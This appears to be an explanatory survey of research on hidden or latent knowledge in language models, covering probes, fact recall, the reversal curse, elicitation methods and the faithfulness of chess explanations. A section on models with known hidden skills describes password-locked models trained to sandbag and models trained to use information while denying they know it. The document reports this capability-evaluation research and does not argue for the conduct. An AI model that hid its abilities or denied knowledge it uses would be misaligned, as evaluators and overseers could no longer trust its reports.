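Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. By string probability, "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW Group" and "BMW engines", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none of the wrong answers, so K = 2/6, or 0.33. When the model checks each proposed answer, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than two wrong answers and ties with the third, and "Volvo" scores higher than one, so K = 3/6. K depends only on the order of the scores, and the probe ranks all six pairs correctly, so its K = 1. But it scores every answer below 0.5, so a simple yes-or-no reading of the probe would reject the right answers too.

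The study covered three open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. Each answered about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For every question, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers at random and added the right answer if it had not come up. Another language model graded the answers.

The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average lead over the best external method was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These figures are relative, so if the best external method ranked half of the pairs correctly, a 40% lead would mean that the probe ranked 70% of them correctly.

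The best external method was always the one in which the model checked a proposed answer. These models are better at judging answers than at producing them, so part of the gap between what they store and what they output can be detected without examining their internals.

Gekhman and colleagues also looked for answers that a model ranks first but almost never produces. They counted a question if none of the 1,000 samples was right, the string probability of the right answer was below 0.01, and the probe scored that answer above every wrong one. On average, 7.2% of the questions met all three conditions. Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. On the questions about spouses, the samples contained an average of more than 200 different wrong answers per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

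In practice, better selection helps only a little. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### What a probe learns from its training

A probe is itself a small trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of detecting knowledge already in the language model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the most obvious version of this problem by using a probe that computes only a weighted sum of the activations. They trained it on 2,000 questions about other facts, so it could not have memorised who makes the B58.

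The probe could still have learned to detect how probable an answer is, rather than whether it is right. Its training examples of right answers were the ones each model assigned the highest probability, and its wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely text more common. But this shortcut would fail on the 7.2% of questions where the right answer is very improbable, and the probe succeeds on those.

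Shortcuts in the wording are harder to rule out. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small open models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered yes for all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid. A probe on its activations ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

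Villuri and colleagues then removed the premises from the model's input, and the probe still scored 0.82. The model can't deduce anything without premises, so about two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing could have come from the conclusion alone. The conclusion's wording can give clues. For example, negating a sentence often makes it sound less plausible. In another test, the models wrote their own conclusions, and a classifier given only ten surface features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted which conclusions were right at least as well as the probes did.

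Something similar could have helped the probe in *Inside-Out*. In the Volvo example, a classifier could rank all six pairs correctly by scoring answers higher when they share a word with the question. *Inside-Out* compares its probe with the model's own probabilities, but not with a classifier given only the text, so it does not show how much of the 40% comes from such clues.

Villuri and colleagues also object that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Qwen3-0.6B always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but the difference was larger for valid conclusions. Ranking the conclusions by this difference, without a probe, scored 0.89. Using a better cut-off between yes and no raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing it four worked examples had almost the same effect. The older text-davinci-003 had a similar bias towards "yes" when judging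 grammar. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the output probabilities.

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked. Raising or lowering all of a model's "correct" probabilities by the same amount would not change their ranking, and the probe still ranked the answers better. The two studies' results may differ because the premises of a logic problem are in the prompt, while a fact about a bus has to come from what the model stored in training. Villuri and colleagues tested only synthetic problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so their result does not show that models have equally little hidden factual knowledge.

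Gekhman and colleagues also read the activations without altering them, whereas Karvonen altered Chess-GPT's internal board to check that the model used it. The activations Gekhman and colleagues read therefore probably contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but their evidence doesn't show that the model could use it to write an answer.

### Facts that need their original context

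Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can probe the internals of GPT-5 or Gemini 3, so Calderon and colleagues use a model's answers to test whether it has stored a fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. They collected more than 4 million responses from 13 models. Each model answered each question eight times with thinking, meaning written reasoning before the answer, and eight times without. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are right.

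A fact counts as stored if the model can either continue the Wikipedia article correctly from the point just before the fact appears, or answer a question placed at the end of that partial text. It counts as recalled only if the model correctly answers four questions without the text. Two ask for the item that comes later in the article, such as the club where Oasis first played, and two ask the reverse, with Oasis as the answer.

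Calderon and colleagues do not let models think during the storage test, because a model could use that thinking to work out a fact it had never stored. They also chose facts that the preceding text does not reveal, but a passage of about 100 words can still narrow the possible answers.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts without thinking, and 11 to 12% even with thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models' errors come mostly from failed recall, not from missing knowledge.

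Some of this gap comes from the rules for passing, which require a model to pass only one of the two storage tasks but all four recall questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass at least one storage task 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) but all four recall questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), a gap of 33 points from the rules alone. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. When only the direct questions counted, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts. It could still supply the rest, about one in six, in the original context but not when asked directly.

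Calderon and colleagues make a similar argument about rare facts, which they describe as stored but hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% from the least visited fifth and 84.6% from the most visited, a difference of 21 points.

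In terms of failure rates, rare facts were eleven times as likely as popular ones to be missing (5.5% against 0.5%) but only 2.4 times as likely to be stored but not recalled. The first ratio is imprecise because 0.5% of the popular facts is only about two facts. Recall failures cause most of the errors on rare facts, but rarity may not affect recall more than it affects storage.

Smaller models more often lack the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion. Recall failures were more common in the larger models, partly because a model can only fail to recall what it has stored. The explanation for a wrong answer therefore depends on the model. If a 1-billion-parameter model cannot name a band, it probably never stored the name. If GPT-5 cannot, it probably stored the name but failed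 to recall it.

Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models trained to think had stored but could not recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they had not stored. If thinking mainly helped models deduce or guess answers, the difference should have been smaller, since the questions need no chain of reasoning. Some facts may have missed the cutoff for recall by only one or two responses out of eight, and these would sometimes pass on a second try without any thinking. That would inflate the recovery figure, but probably not enough to explain the recovery of half the failed facts.

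Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge found by probes may consist of these same unrecalled facts, detected inside the model. If so, the right context could help the model recall them. One test would be to give the same three models the 7.2% of questions from *Inside-Out*, with the original Wikipedia text before each question.

### Supplying the first token

Text-generation software does not revise tokens it has already picked, so a wrong first token can commit a model to a wrong answer. Sok and colleagues tested how many errors begin this way. Their method, first-token cueing, starts the model's response with the first token of the right answer and lets the model continue.

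They used 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and three sets of English questions. They left out single-token answers, since the cue would reveal the whole answer. In 13 of the models, the cue corrected 40 to 50% of the errors. In the other three, which were initially the least accurate, it corrected fewer, down to about a fifth. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of their errors.

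A random first token made every model less accurate. A plausible but wrong first token also made Llama 3.1 less accurate, so the correction depends on which token the model receives. Even without a cue, the difficulty appears at the first token, where a model's uncertainty is highest. In Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty at that token predicted whether the answer would be right almost as well as uncertainty over the whole answer did.

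However, the cue carries information. Someone who does not know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well guess Paris after hearing that it starts with P. The results in other languages show that the amount of information matters. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the cue helped much less than in English.

In 43% of the errors of Llama 3.1 8B, the right start was already among the tokens that together made up 95% of the model's first-token probability, so the cue added little information. The cue corrected about half of these errors, but it also corrected 40% of the rest. Guessing from the cue is most likely in the latter cases, so Sok and colleagues designed a control for them.

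In this crossed-cue control, the researchers paired questions whose answers were the same broad type, such as two places or two people. They gave each question the first token of its own answer and, separately, the first token of its partner's answer. The question about the 1900 Olympics might get "P" for Paris in one trial and "L" for London in another. They matched the pairs so that the model had given the two first tokens similar probabilities beforehand. Every token was the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for another, so a token that almost forces a particular ending, such as "Leon" for "Leonardo", could not favour the right answers overall.

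The models followed both cues. Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer on 74% of the questions after the right cue and 78% after the wrong one, so a changed answer is not a sign of knowledge. But on 60 to 67% of the questions, depending on the model, the models were more certain of the words that came after the right cue than of those after the wrong one. A model with no knowledge of the answers should be at about 50%.

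This answers only part of the objection. If a model recognised the right start in some cases and picked one of the two at random in the others, a rate of 60 to 67% would mean that it recognised the right start in only a fifth to a third of all cases. Some of this apparent recognition may also come from the question. If the question asks for a Norwegian playwright, the start of another person's name may not lead to any Norwegian playwright, which could make the model less certain even if it doesn't know the answer. Sok and colleagues found the same preference in Llama 3.1 8B with narrower answer types, so this is less likely to explain the whole effect.

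Some independent evidence also suggests that the models had stored the corrected facts. Sok and colleagues had the models answer each question 16 times without the cue, reasoning before each answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one right answer for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors.

A model that recognises the right start may still fail to find it. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 different first characters and keep the continuation it was most certain of, accuracy improved only slightly. The candidates included a right answer for two thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more certain of its original mistake.

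### How training can leave a fact hard to reach

Two studies from September 2023 showed how a model can learn a fact and still fail questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on these texts, then trained them further on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

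A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the biographies word for word but failed most questions about the people in them. The companion paper on manipulating knowledge, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports an average accuracy of 9.7%. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose above 96%. The further training on questions was the same in both cases, so the models had not failed merely because they had not learned to answer questions.

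Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to study why a model may fail to recall a fact from its training text. In models trained on varied biographies of each person, the activations at a person's name already contained nearly all of that person's details. In models trained on a single biography per person, the information was spread over the other words of the text, so the name alone was not enough to retrieve it. For example, if the biography always gives the employer after the birthplace and university, the model may learn to predict the employer from the name and those details together, and then fail when a question contains only the name.

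Such a model would pass Calderon and colleagues' storage test, which supplies the preceding text, but fail the recall questions. The biographies also suggest that rare facts are hard to recall because text on the internet may describe an obscure person in only a few ways, while it describes a famous one in many.

Allen-Zhu and Li found two ways to reduce the problem besides rewriting every biography. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training from the start raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Giving only some people varied biographies also improved answers about the rest. Large models train on text that contains many questions and many famous people, so the problem should be smaller for them than for the small models in the study. A later study, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), adapts the same biographies and also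 treats varied wording as a condition for learning facts instead of memorising text.

The other 2023 study, *The Reversal Curse*, concerns word order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on made-up facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order.

| Order in training | Accuracy on questions in the same order | Accuracy on questions in the reverse order |
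| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Berglund and colleagues also found that, given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set. So in this case the reverse fact seems to be missing, not merely out of reach. The model could easily reverse a statement that was in its prompt, so it understood what "is" means.

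"The Reversal Curse" also looked for this pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities tested, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4 saw each order in training, and its training to protect privacy may have made it avoid some of the questions.

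The training objective explains most of the effect. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a model that reads "A is B" learns to predict B after A, and nothing in that example trains it to predict A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. Training on one order leaves the weights that would link B back to A at zero, so the right name scores the same as every wrong one. This matches what Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3.

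Later experiments also indicate that word order is the cause. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models that had seen facts in both orders did about equally well in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reverse questions by also training models on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. They argue that more ordinary text will not solve the problem, since most facts are rare however much text a developer collects.

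Calderon and colleagues propose that the reversal curse is now a recall problem. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its stored facts on reverse questions, 9 points less than on direct ones, and with thinking the gap fell to 2 points. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did meaningfully worse in the reverse direction. Calderon and colleagues argue that if the models had learned the link in only one direction, they should have failed the reverse questions in this format too.

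This does not follow, because a multiple-choice question lets a model recall a fact in whichever direction it can. If the options for the band that first played at the Boardwalk club include Oasis, the model can recall where Oasis first played and match that to the question, without having to recall Oasis from the name of the club. Thinking can help in the same way, since a model can list a few bands and check each one.

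Evidence from other kinds of model also suggests that the two directions of a fact are separate. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that learn by filling in missing words, which can be at either end of a fact. These models can answer reverse questions only if training has made them predict the name that the question asks for. Their activations look more like two separate entries than one fact that can be recalled in either direction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that models that read text in both directions still have some reversal failures.

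Coda-Forno and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or Gemini 3, which may have been trained on many of the WikiProfile facts in both orders. But if the two directions are separate in those models too, whether a fact is missing depends on the question. A model that has learned only where Oasis first played has the fact when asked about Oasis but has to search for it when asked about the club.

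## What elicitation can and cannot show

Elicitation means changing the prompt, the number of attempts or the training to get a model to show what it can do. A model may give the correct answer, Oasis, only on its fiftieth attempt, or play legal chess only after training on thousands of games. Passing the test in this way does not establish whether the model had the fact or skill beforehand.

Gwern Branwen (2020) made a widely repeated claim about GPT-3, the model OpenAI released that year: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed at something, Gwern usually found a prompt and settings that worked eventually. Gwern's essay *GPT 3* compares a bad prompt to an IQ test taken by a child who dislikes the psychologist. The child can hardly do well by accident, but can easily do badly for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

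One working prompt is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every possible prompt. Taken literally, this standard would make any claimed skill impossible to refute, because a believer can always blame the prompt. In practice, some successes are weak evidence of a skill, and enough failures of the right kind do count against it.

### Changing the prompt

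The mildest form of elicitation is rewriting the question. GPT-3 did worse than chance on a benchmark about the meanings of words in context, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. It also got much better at arithmetic when the numbers were written with commas. Adding commas doesn't teach a model arithmetic, so GPT-3 must already have had the skill but been unable to apply it to numbers without commas.

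Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. If the task is to translate single French words, it is reasonable to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to give it a French–English dictionary.

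A chess prompt can easily reveal good moves by accident. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that list every legal move in standard notation, which marks check with "+" and checkmate with "#". In one example, a small model correctly chooses Qg7#, but its reasoning places the black king in the centre of the board when the king is in the corner. A program with no knowledge of chess would have chosen the same move by searching for "#". Removing the marks from the list would show whether the model needed them.

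A new prompt can also produce right answers by making the model give the same response too often, including where it is wrong. Some people believed that GPT-3 could recognise nonsense questions if the prompt told it to dismiss them with "Yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried a version of this prompt on meaningful questions. GPT-3 dismissed three of them and answered "I don't know" to several easy ones. Davis had added the "I don't know" option, but GPT-3 still dismissed the same three questions when he used the original wording. A prompt that brings out a new behaviour therefore needs testing on questions where that behaviour would be wrong.

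Trying many prompts can also make guessing look like a modest skill. Suppose a model only guesses on 50 questions with two options each, and a researcher tries 20 prompts. If the guesses are independent, the best prompt will score about 63% on average. The researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

### Adding worked examples

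Worked examples can show a model what kind of answer the user wants, but they can also teach it the skill being tested. Gwern's essay describes GPT-3 as learning new tasks from its prompt, and says that the longer the prompt, the more it resembles training. If so, success after many examples does not prove that the model already had the skill. Several hundred solved chess puzzles, unlike the three examples in Dynomight's prompts, might teach a model some tactics.

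One control is to keep the format of the examples but remove the skill, for instance by replacing the good moves with random legal ones. If the model improves just as much, the examples only showed it how to answer. If it improves only with the good moves, it may have learned some chess from them, or they may have indicated that the game was between strong players, whose moves it could already predict.

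Examples in a prompt do not always help, so a model's failure when given them does not prove it lacks the skill either. *GPT 3* cites a finding by Reynolds and McDonell that a translation prompt with ten examples did worse than one without examples. GPT-3 apparently treated the ten sentences as a story to continue.

### Trying many times

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

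(1 − p)ⁿ.

A skill that appears in 1% of attempts will therefore go unseen in 100 attempts with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of no success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on a model's success rate when every attempt fails. After 1,000 failures, setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003. A success rate above 0.3% would have produced such a run of failures less than 5% of the time, so the rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The failures are evidence that the model can't do the task with that prompt and those settings, but the rate might be 50% with a different prompt.

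The attempts must also be independent. At temperature 0 the output does not vary, so a thousand attempts show no more than one. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* notes that GPT-3 at temperature 0 can give the same wrong answer every time, even when sampling at a higher temperature and ranking the results would nearly always find the right one. The commenter adds that some of the GPT-3 errors people were sharing came about this way.

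More attempts also make lucky guesses more likely. In the position after "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", Black has 29 legal moves. A program choosing at random has a 1 − (28/29)¹⁰⁰, or 97%, chance of finding the best move at least once in 100 attempts, so a single success in 100 does not show skill. If a puzzle requires three correct moves, with 30 legal options each time, random play would solve it on average once in 27,000 attempts, so one success in 100 would be surprising. The control for repeated sampling is the success rate of a guesser that knows the format but lacks the skill.

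Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. If a model suggests 100 moves and a chess engine picks out the right one, much of the skill is the engine's.

### Revealing a skill and teaching it

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples, is the hardest method to interpret because it changes the model itself. It can reveal a skill the model already had or teach a new one, and the final score may be the same either way.

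In extreme cases, the amount of data helps show whether training taught a skill or elicited one the model already had. Zhang and colleagues trained ChessLLM, rated 1788, on 20 billion tokens of chess, which clearly taught it to play. If a single example is enough to make a model write good computer programs, the model must have known how to program already. For cases in between, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much a model absorbs from its training data.

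Their measure starts from how surprising each answer is to the model. If the model gives the right answer probability q, the surprise is −log₂ q bits, so an answer with probability one quarter costs two bits. Let ℓᵢ be the surprise of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and L the average surprise of new answers once training is over. The excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

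Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.2. The first stays at 2 for ten examples and then drops to 0.2, so its total excess over the final loss is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The second improves steadily, so its excess averages 0.9 bits per example and totals about 900. Tests before and after training would not distinguish the two models, but the second had to learn far more from the data. This invented example shows why Donoway and colleagues say that accuracy alone does not show whether training revealed a skill or taught it.

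A low total still does not prove that training revealed a skill the model already had. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can be very informative when the underlying rule is simple, so a model might learn something new from very little data. Learning the answer format also causes rapid early improvement unrelated to the skill. Their paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models but does not set a number of bits above which training counts as teaching.

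Speed of learning gives similar evidence. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the code numbers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the term if at least one answer was right. The model learned those terms after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and the others after 11.4. Each pass included five wordings of every fact, so these averages correspond to about 15 and 57 presentations. The difference remained after they accounted for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature.

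Some of the credited terms could have been lucky guesses, but probably not many. If the model had guessed at random among the codes for all 18,961 terms on the list, its 40,000 samples would have contained about two right answers. The reported percentages imply that around 60 terms passed.

The final scores show that the training also taught the model new facts. The model learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of those without. The second group was much larger, so it accounted for about nine tenths of the codes the model had learned by the end. A few of these may have been weakly stored all along, because a fact that the model recalls in 1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 samples. But weak storage is unlikely to explain most of them.

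Facts left out of the training data are a cleaner test. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model on the codes of 400 genetic terms and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. It gave the right code for 5.8% of these at some point during training, more often when it had latent knowledge of them. The training data did not contain those codes, so training probably brought out knowledge the model already had. The 5.8% is a generous count, however, because it includes any term the model got right after even one of 20 passes, and an answer that was nearly a tie could change by chance.

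The best control is to give the same training to a similar model known to lack the skill. If training on one example makes the tested model good at chess but leaves the control model bad at it, the skill did not come from the example. This comparison is rarely possible with commercial models because their training data is secret. Researchers can instead build models whose hidden skills they know.

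### Models with a known hidden skill

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information.

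Two of their results are hard to explain if the training taught the models new skills. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, made the locked models better than Llama 7B, and they could not have copied that extra skill from the examples. Training on one subject also restored performance in others. In both cases, the training seems to have made the models use skills they already had.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training favours the ones that score well, was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden performance on some tasks when the locked model's visible answers were already fairly good. It failed when the model initially produced random text, because there were no good answers to favour. The sampling arithmetic suggests the same limit, since training cannot reward a skill that never appears in the model's attempts.

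In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) came closer to reproducing the gap between use and report by training models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to the user's gender but denied having any information about it. Another followed a coded instruction without disclosing it, and a third gave hints about a word it would not say. All three used the hidden information about as well as an ordinary model given the same information in its prompt.

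A second, smaller language model then tried to identify each secret. With the best elicitation methods, it identified the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time, but the methods were largely ineffective for the secret word. Random guessing would have identified the gender half the time.

Cywiński and colleagues also ran a control that most elicitation studies lack. They applied their methods for reading information from inside the model to the original model, which had never learned the secret. Those readings did not help the guesser, except for a small benefit with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The readings from the model that had learned the secret therefore reflected the secret, not just the method or the question.

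These experiments prove that a language model can use a fact while denying that it knows it, and they show which methods miss a secret known to be there. They can't show how often ordinary models have hidden skills, because the researchers put the secrets there. A method that works on these models also may not work on ordinary ones. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models on too narrow a set of conversations, which left traces of the secret throughout the models' activity and made some methods look unrealistically good. They fixed this by mixing in unrelated conversations, but the secrets still came from a single round of fine-tuning.

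Greenblatt and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a skill hidden by brief fine-tuning may be easier to recover than one a model never learned to apply. When they trained small models from the start to hide a skill, recovering it took two to four times as much data. That was still not much data, but the models had only 18 million parameters and performed an artificial task. *The Elicitation Game*, another study of models with hidden skills, notes that people have found new capabilities in ordinary models long after their release, which means the methods available at release had evidently missed them.

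### Chess training that levelled off

Hwang and colleagues tested how much chess skill reinforcement learning could bring out in three open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles, either rewarding only the right move or scoring every move with a specialised chess network rated 2299. Scoring every move usually worked better, but all the models levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the test puzzles, compared with 66.5% for chess models rated 1800.

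Hwang and colleagues think the models had too little chess knowledge for the training to build on. Showing two of them 1,000 explanations by OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning did not raise the limit on their performance. Models that did not receive the list of legal moves learned nothing useful. In a separate test, every model scored 0.0% at writing the FEN of the position after one to five moves.

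This explanation is plausible for models of this size, but it assumes that a model that fails a test lacks the knowledge. The FEN test is especially strict, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Hwang and colleagues also asked the models to choose the better of two moves. The completion models scored between 12.7% and 42.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They probably often failed to name either move, so their scores reflect trouble with the answer format more than weakness at chess. The chat versions scored 52% to 54%, which is better evidence of missing knowledge because they could at least follow the instructions.

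The marks for check ("+") and checkmate ("#") make the other results harder to interpret. Training went much worse when Hwang and colleagues switched to a notation that gives only the starting and finishing squares of a move. They suggest that the models had seen less of this notation in pre-training. But the notation also lacks the two marks, and leaving out the list of legal moves removes them too. Both changes may have hurt performance partly because they took away these hints.

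The improvement to 25% or 30% may partly reflect chess the models learned during training rather than hidden skill, because the rewards came from a strong chess network. The limit could also be higher, since the training used each position only about once, and a chat version of one model did better than its completion version.

*ChessArena* also assumes that knowledge has to come first. Its two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on conversations about chess and then on games before reinforcement learning started. The failure Hwang and colleagues found suggests that their three small models had little hidden chess skill to reveal. Given ChessLLM's success, it is probably not a general limit on language models. It is also much weaker evidence about GPT-4o, which improved greatly without any training.

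### Standards for capability tests

Evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities face the same problem, and missing a skill can have serious consequences. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore aims to uncover everything people could use a model to achieve, including with external tools. This range is broader than the skills the model already has. For example, a language model connected to a chess engine can win nearly any game, which matters if the concern is cheating but doesn't measure how well the model itself plays.

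The difference between revealing a skill and teaching one still matters for safety. Donoway and colleagues point out that someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a skill the model already has, while teaching it a new one is likely to take more.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing setup unless it explains how the testers elicited the ability. It examines whether academic papers in five applied fields give readers enough information to judge such claims. By that standard, "GPT-4 plays chess at 1300" is incomplete without the prompt, the settings and the rule for handling illegal moves. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting evaluations. Fixing the number of prompts and attempts beforehand would make it harder to present a lucky result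 from one of 20 prompts as a skill, or to stop after three failures and declare the skill absent.

Registration cannot help when nobody knows the right answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines methods for such cases, such as getting a model to say whether another AI has broken the law in a way people would not notice. Researchers usually test these methods on standard benchmarks, where they know the answers. The paper warns that this can make a method look better than it is, and that the weakness may stay hidden until the method fails catastrophically. In chess, researchers could find such a failure at once by checking the model's answers with an engine.

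## Whether an explanation describes what chose the move

A chess engine can grade a move but cannot check why a model chose it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the decision. An explanation of Nc6 such as "it defends the pawn" can be true and well written without being faithful.

How much the chess evidence shows depends on whether GPT-4's explanations describe how it chose its moves. Harth judged most of the explanations from move 20 on to be wrong. If they were faithful, GPT-4 was choosing moves for bad reasons. If not, it may have had better reasons than it gave, but then its fluent explanations earlier in the game were not evidence of understanding either.

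### Recovering a move from its explanation

A specific explanation should let a reader work out which move it is about, even when the move is blanked out. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tests this with 200 Lichess endgame puzzles rated 500 to 2,000.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini received each position as a FEN, chose a move and explained it in three styles: briefly, with calculation, and as if teaching. Software then removed the names of moves from the explanation. Another model, the decoder, received the position and the masked explanation and tried to name the move. Parfenova counted how often the decoder named GPT-4.1-mini's move and how often it named the puzzle's solution.

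When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered its own move in 38% to 40% of cases, depending on the style, and the solution in only 6% to 9%. The difference is mostly due to GPT-4.1-mini's bad play, since a faithful explanation of a wrong move should lead the reader to that move. The model chose the right move about 8% of the time, and only about half of its moves were legal.

The 38% to 40% is harder to interpret. A model that sees the same position twice may choose the same move twice, with or without an explanation. With other models as decoders, recovery fell to between 6% and 10%. Parfenova also gave these decoders different combinations of position and explanation on 50 of the puzzles:

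| What the decoder received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0% | 0% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The percentages show how often the decoder named GPT-4.1-mini's move. Adding masked explanations to the position raised them so little that the gain could be chance. The explanations helped these decoders identify the move mostly by naming it.

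The decoders may also have been too weak to use the rest. With a masked explanation, Llama produced a readable move only 44% of the time and Qwen 37%, and Parfenova counted the other answers as failures. When Llama did produce a readable move, it matched GPT-4.1-mini's choice about 17% of the time with the masked explanation and 9% without it. The most useful control would have been to give GPT-4.1-mini the position alone, which would have shown how much of its 38% to 40% came from the explanation.

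Masking is also imprecise. Words about pawn promotion remained in 57% of the masked explanations that Parfenova checked, and in an endgame with one advanced pawn, such a word can reveal the move. Stricter masking removes these words but may also remove legitimate reasons for the move.

Familiar chess ideas made explanations easier to decode without making the moves much better. In pawn endings, the decoder recovered 55% of the moves when the explanation mentioned an idea typical of those endings, such as the opposition between the kings, and 26% when it did not. The moves were right 14% of the time with such an idea and 11% without one. In rook endings, explanations with a typical idea were also easier to decode, but their moves were right less often.

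Even perfect recovery would not make an explanation faithful, and Parfenova treats it only as a proxy. A more direct test would remove the stated reason from the position and check whether the model still plays the move. This test would need a control. In one of Parfenova's smaller experiments, shifting a king or pawn in 25 of the puzzles changed the chosen move in 96% of the altered positions. If almost any change to the board changes the move, then seeing the move change when the stated reason is removed is weak evidence that the reason mattered. Researchers would have to show that removing the reason changes the move more often than an unrelated change does.

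### The same puzzles as a test of hidden skill

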